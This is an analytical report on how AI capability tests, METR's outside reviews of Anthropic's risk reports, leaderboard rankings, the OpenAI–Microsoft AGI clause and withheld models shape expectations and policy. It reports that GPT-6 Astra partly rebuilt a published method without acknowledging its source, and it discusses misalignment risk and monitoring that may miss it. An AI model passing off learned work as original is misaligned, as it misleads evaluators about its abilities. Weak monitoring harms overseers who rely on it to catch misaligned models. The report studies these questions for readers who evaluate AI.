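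| Threshold | What Epoch AI's test suggests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost | Strong evidence that these two models couldn't |
| OpenAI's Critical level: a superhuman research agent | Strong evidence that neither model was one |
| OpenAI's High level: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Little evidence, since such an assistant needn't invent anything |
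| Anthropic: AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Little evidence, since people could still supply the ideas |

AI could speed up research a great deal without passing Epoch AI's test. Suppose researchers spend 60% of their time writing programs and running experiments, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours would take 46 (40 of thinking and 6 of programming and experiments). Researchers would get more than twice as much done without the models having any original ideas, although doubling their output isn't the same as doubling progress.

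The test also lacks a human comparison group. Epoch AI compared the models with a method that worked well enough to publish, and most research ideas don't. If ten competent researchers had received the same problem and computing time, perhaps only one or two would have matched the published method. The 15% result shows that the models fell short of a successful project, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

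The test soon became less useful for newer models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having learned about the human method in training, so they no longer had to invent it. Astra partly rebuilt the method without acknowledging its source. Both models did better than the earlier ones but still fell short, which suggests that models still had difficulty carrying out an idea, not just thinking of one. Epoch AI will need another unseen discovery to test originality again.

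*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, in which agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The post argues that most benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the study found the same weakness in judgement as Epoch AI's test.

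### What outside reviewers could confirm

A company that judges its own models could ask outsiders to check its reasoning. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's research threshold. That threshold is meant to be an early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

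Another danger is that misaligned models might cause catastrophic harm when Anthropic uses them for important work. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were reliable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

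A method that can't reliably detect a high risk provides little reassurance when it reports a low one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the method correctly reports a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the method misses a high risk 80% of the time, a report of low risk lowers the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 9%. If it misses a high risk only 10% of the time, the same report lowers the chance to about 1%.

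METR's agreement may also be short-lived. If the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens with each more capable model. Evaluators would then need good capability tests to know when the argument no longer holds, but METR had already failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5, one of the models in the report.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

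Such access doesn't necessarily help the public check the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it noted that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether another expert would have read that evidence differently.

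### What a lower score proves

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous by weakening one ability. Suppose a company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The company removes material about cyberattacks from its new model's training data, which lowers the new model's score on the test from 90% to 80%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 10% to 20%, but undid only a sixth of the gain over the previous model. Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which the company would want to keep.

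A drop to 80% may or may not make the model safer, depending on which tasks it now fails. If it can no longer do the steps attackers find hardest, the drop could matter more than one would expect from the score. But attackers can usually try again, and if the failures are random, a second attempt at each task would raise the success rate to 96%.

The score also doesn't show whether the model is below a danger threshold. If the cutoff is 85%, the company can point out that removing the material brought the model's score below it, but real attacks won't necessarily have become any harder. Such a cutoff gives developers a reason to remove just enough material to get below it.

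If anyone can download the model, an attacker could try to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further or giving it documents. Evaluators could try the same methods under controlled conditions. If the score quickly returned to about 90%, the removal would have provided little protection against a determined attacker. If it stayed near 80% after a serious effort, the company would have much better evidence that the model had lost an ability.

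## How rankings and danger labels shape expectations, investment and policy

AI rankings and danger labels may change the things they describe. Developers can train models to get a particular ranking or label, so a cutoff on a hacking test can affect how a company trains its next model. Buyers and investors can act on rankings and labels, and laws and contracts can attach consequences to them.

The evidence for these effects varies in quality. An experiment can show that training for a test raises the score. A rise in share prices when a company releases a model shows only that the two happened together, and a remark about what investors want is an anecdote.

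### Competing for a place on a leaderboard

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it their target. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking by public votes. They examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about the Chatbot Arena rankings, found that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and published a score only for the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from universities.

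Choosing the best score from many versions of a model exaggerates the model's ability, even if the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two identical versions will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference is within the margin of error. That is true. With margins of about 20 points, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can publish the higher of two such scores may gain several places without improving its model.

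LMArena has a better argument about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The result depends on how much the versions' scores are assumed to vary, and LMArena says the paper's assumption was arbitrary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Under the usual chess rating formula, a model with an 11-point lead would win only about 52% of direct comparisons, though 11 points can change the order of closely ranked models.

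The advantage from luck also shrinks as new people vote. If a model's score after 2,000 votes is 20 points too high, another 2,000 votes should reduce the error to about 10 points. LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

LMArena also argues that private tests lead to real improvement because they help developers find the version people like best. This is fair if the ranking is meant to show what voters like, but not if readers take it as a ranking of general ability. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address the main complaint, that developers could enter dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the ones that did badly.

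The two kinds of ranking can differ widely, as they did for Llama 4. The Decoder reports that Meta admitted entering a version optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did much worse. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's generative AI group.

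The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions resembling those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI system judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. Still, the experiment shows that developers can greatly raise a model's score on one kind of test without making the model much better in general.

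Large companies have more of this data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to about 39%.

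Both sides have an interest in the dispute. The AI company Cohere led the study and competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena's influence depends on people trusting its rankings.

### What investors react to

Developers presumably make this effort because a high rank is worth something. Reiter (2025), who studies how to evaluate AI, writes that leaderboard positions are "worth real money (especially from investors)". Zhu states that rankings influence what organisations buy and what regulators examine. Both claims are plausible, but neither author tests them.

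Economists can look for such effects with an event study, which compares a price change around a certain date with the change expected without the event. Suppose a group of shares usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market rises by 1% on the day a company releases a model, the group should rise by 1.5%. If the group rises by 2.5% instead, the extra percentage point may be due to the release.

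*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to 65 releases. It sorts companies by how closely their shares had followed AI-related movements over the previous 13 weeks, then subtracts the returns of the least exposed companies from those of the most exposed. After adjusting for the market, it finds these average differences in percentage points:

| Period | 29 releases by leading developers | 36 releases by others |
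|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Release day and next day | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Release day and next five days | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Investors seem to have reacted more to releases by leading developers, at least at first. But the study defines these developers by name (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek), not by how their models ranked. A famous company's release also brings publicity, new products and new prices, any of which could move share prices. Companies may also time releases to coincide with conferences or other good news.

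The choice of dates can also affect the results, because researchers who choose a date because prices moved are bound to find a price movement. The study dates DeepSeek-R1 to 27 January 2025, when American investors reacted to it and shares in AI chipmakers fell sharply, although DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Yields should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save, or if they think the world may end, because savings would then be useless. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or had come to think extreme outcomes less likely.

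This result is hard to interpret because it rests on a small number of releases, and several weeks of bond prices also reflect news about inflation and central banks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds releases of open-weight models, compares the price changes with changes around placebo dates, and finds that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. If this finding holds, markets may not react to all AI progress in the same way.

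These studies are better evidence than anecdotes, but they can't separate the effect of a ranking from the effect of the model. A corrected ranking would be more useful, because the ranking changes while the models stay the same. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its time horizons, which lowered the published figures. If share prices had moved after that, the new figures would be a much more likely cause than the models.

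### The METR chart in public debate

METR's chart has reached a wide audience outside AI research. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the chart's trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped make climate change a public issue.

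People have used METR's chart both to plan investments, as companies did with Moore's law, and to argue for restraint, as others did with the Keeling Curve. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They also presume that it has convinced many people that investments in AI will pay off.

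The evidence for either influence is anecdotal. People who already wanted a slowdown could cite the chart without having changed their minds, and nobody has traced a particular investment to it. Cotra's revised forecast is a clearer case of a measurement changing someone's expectations, but Cotra works at METR and follows its results much more closely than most investors or senators.

### Old models, and claims about "AI"

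Academic papers can have the opposite effect and make AI seem less capable than it is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in these papers with the best model available at the time of each paper's tests.

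They could calculate this gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress.

The true gap may be much smaller. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller in these papers because teams that report dates are more careful, or because the estimated dates for other papers are too late. If a team tested a model in January and the estimated date is in June, the model will look more outdated than it was.

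The gap grew by about 4 points a year, but this doesn't mean researchers became slower. If they had always tested models that were nine months behind, the gap would have been about 6 points when the index was rising by 8.3 points a year, and almost 12 points when it was rising by 15.5. (This depends on the distances on the index being meaningful, which sceptics dispute.)

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. In their made-up example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, without tools or step-by-step reasoning. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes it.

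Unreported settings make the problem worse. Only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on reasoning models revealed whether reasoning was switched on. A reader can therefore know exactly which model a paper tested but not whether the result applies to the way people use it.

This is good evidence about what papers report, but the study didn't measure whether doctors, journalists or lawmakers changed their minds. It also doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a finding isn't false just because the model tested was behind the frontier, and a newer model might fail the same test.

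### The AGI clause

A label has the most direct effect when a contract attaches consequences to it. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license to Microsoft only technologies that fell short of AGI. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

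According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems would have to meet this profit condition and also outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect a yearly profit until 2029, so the profit condition could have delayed AGI for many years.

A profit test is easier to check than a test of general ability, but profit also depends on competition. Suppose OpenAI and three competitors built equally good systems that could each do every office job. Competition might push prices so low that OpenAI never earned $100 billion. Its system then wouldn't count as AGI under the contract, though the same system might if the competitors went bankrupt.

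Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In October 2025 the companies changed the terms. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). Less depended on the answer than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. Six months later, the companies removed the remaining consequences:

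| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sales of access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |

Microsoft (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone.

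The clause clearly shows that a label can have legal consequences, because the contract specified them. Under the October terms, for example, a decision by the panel would have ended OpenAI's payments. The evidence that the clause changed anyone's behaviour is weaker and consists mostly of reports of tension between the companies. But the companies changed the terms repeatedly, which suggests that neither wanted so much money to depend on a disputed definition.

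OpenAI used the term more freely after the clause was removed. In September 2026, it described GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Five months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have needed the panel's approval and affected billions of dollars. But Astra was also much more capable than earlier models, and announcing an "era" is vaguer than declaring that a particular system is AGI, so this one announcement isn't enough to show that OpenAI used the label because it no longer had those consequences.

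### Models that companies held back

Companies also label some of their own models too risky to release. In the best-known early case, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and other harmful text at scale. Journalists wrote headlines calling the model too dangerous to release.

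OpenAI published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 looks harmless today, and people often cite it as a false alarm. The lack of evidence of misuse counts against the warning but doesn't disprove it, because spam is rarely labeled with the program that wrote it, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The delay was also short, and OpenAI couldn't know in February what people would do with the model. The students' copy is a more serious problem for this kind of policy, because it shows that one company's restraint may delay access to such a model by only a few months.

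When Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, it was worried about a more specific ability. Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic withheld it from the general public and gave it to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

Later events make this concern look reasonable. AI tools helped researchers find the PHP flaws that summer, and attackers also used AI to exploit them. But this doesn't show that restricting Mythos prevented any attacks, because we can't know what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone. The company may also have had other reasons for limiting access, such as the expense of running a large model or a shortage of computers to serve everyone.

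For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, but by November others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

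Keeping a model inside the company would prevent misuse by the public, but not every danger. Mills notes that unreleased models have caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If only the developer can use its best model, outsiders also have less chance to test it or prepare for its abilities.

### Is danger good advertising?

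A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also implies that the model is powerful, so critics suspect that such warnings are advertising. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined a related term, "criti-hype", for criticism by people who accept a technology's sales claims and turn them into warnings.

GPT-2 fits this charge in some ways. The warning brought OpenAI far more attention than a language model would normally have received in 2019, and outsiders couldn't check the claim because they didn't have the full model. OpenAI had no commercial product to advertise, but it did need investors, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment five months later. The timing isn't evidence that the warning brought in the money, because Microsoft could examine OpenAI's work for itself and had its own reasons for wanting a partner in AI.

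Restricting Mythos could have made the model seem more desirable, and the organisations with early access were also potential customers. But Anthropic gave up revenue from selling it to everyone else. If a model would earn $100 million a month, delaying its release by three months costs $300 million, less the cost of running the model. For the delay to make sense purely as advertising, the publicity would have to be worth more than that.

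Warnings can also frighten investors. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September 2026, after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to the Reuters report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This suggests that investors do not always take warnings as good news about capability.

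This is only one event, and it has several possible causes. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned the previous week, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On the Friday, Reuters had reported that senators were considering new duties for AI companies, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation.

A call for slower development is also different from a warning about one model. If companies slow down, they will buy fewer chips and data centres, so their suppliers' shares should fall whether or not anyone believes AI is dangerous. Anthropic wasn't yet listed on the stock market, so the fall didn't directly affect its share price. The September fall is good evidence that talk of a slowdown can cost the industry money, but weaker evidence that calling a model dangerous costs its developer money.

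Political scrutiny is a more direct drawback. According to the same report, senators were discussing whether to let the government demand proof that AI companies were taking reasonable precautions and send its own auditors to test their products. Reuters said the talks came amid growing alarm about AI, though they began before the leaders' appeal.

The heaviest duties under current laws in California and New York apply to the companies that give the most prominent warnings, not their smallest competitors. These laws don't fit well with the suspicion that large companies want regulation because smaller competitors can't afford to comply, though that suspicion may be partly right.

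The employees' fears are also hard to explain as a publicity campaign by executives, because the employees criticized the executives themselves. Mills reports that employees worried their executives would choose profits over safety, and that several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Still, these sources were anonymous, and employees may own shares that become more valuable if people think the company's models are powerful. Their accounts are good evidence that the fears exist, but much weaker evidence that the models are as dangerous as the employees believe.

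A sincere warning can also be good publicity, so a company that benefits from one hasn't necessarily invented the danger. Checking what the company did is more useful, because one that warns of catastrophe but changes nothing deserves more suspicion. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Such steps make a warning more credible if outsiders can confirm them and the company gave up something valuable.

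In November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed building danger labels into an agreement between AI developers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the agreement to limit how intelligent AI systems become and to require safeguards before each further step. Such an agreement would need a way to measure intelligence. It would also reverse the incentive that leaderboards create, because developers who now look for the version of a model that scores highest would have a reason to look for one that scores just low enough to stay within the limit.
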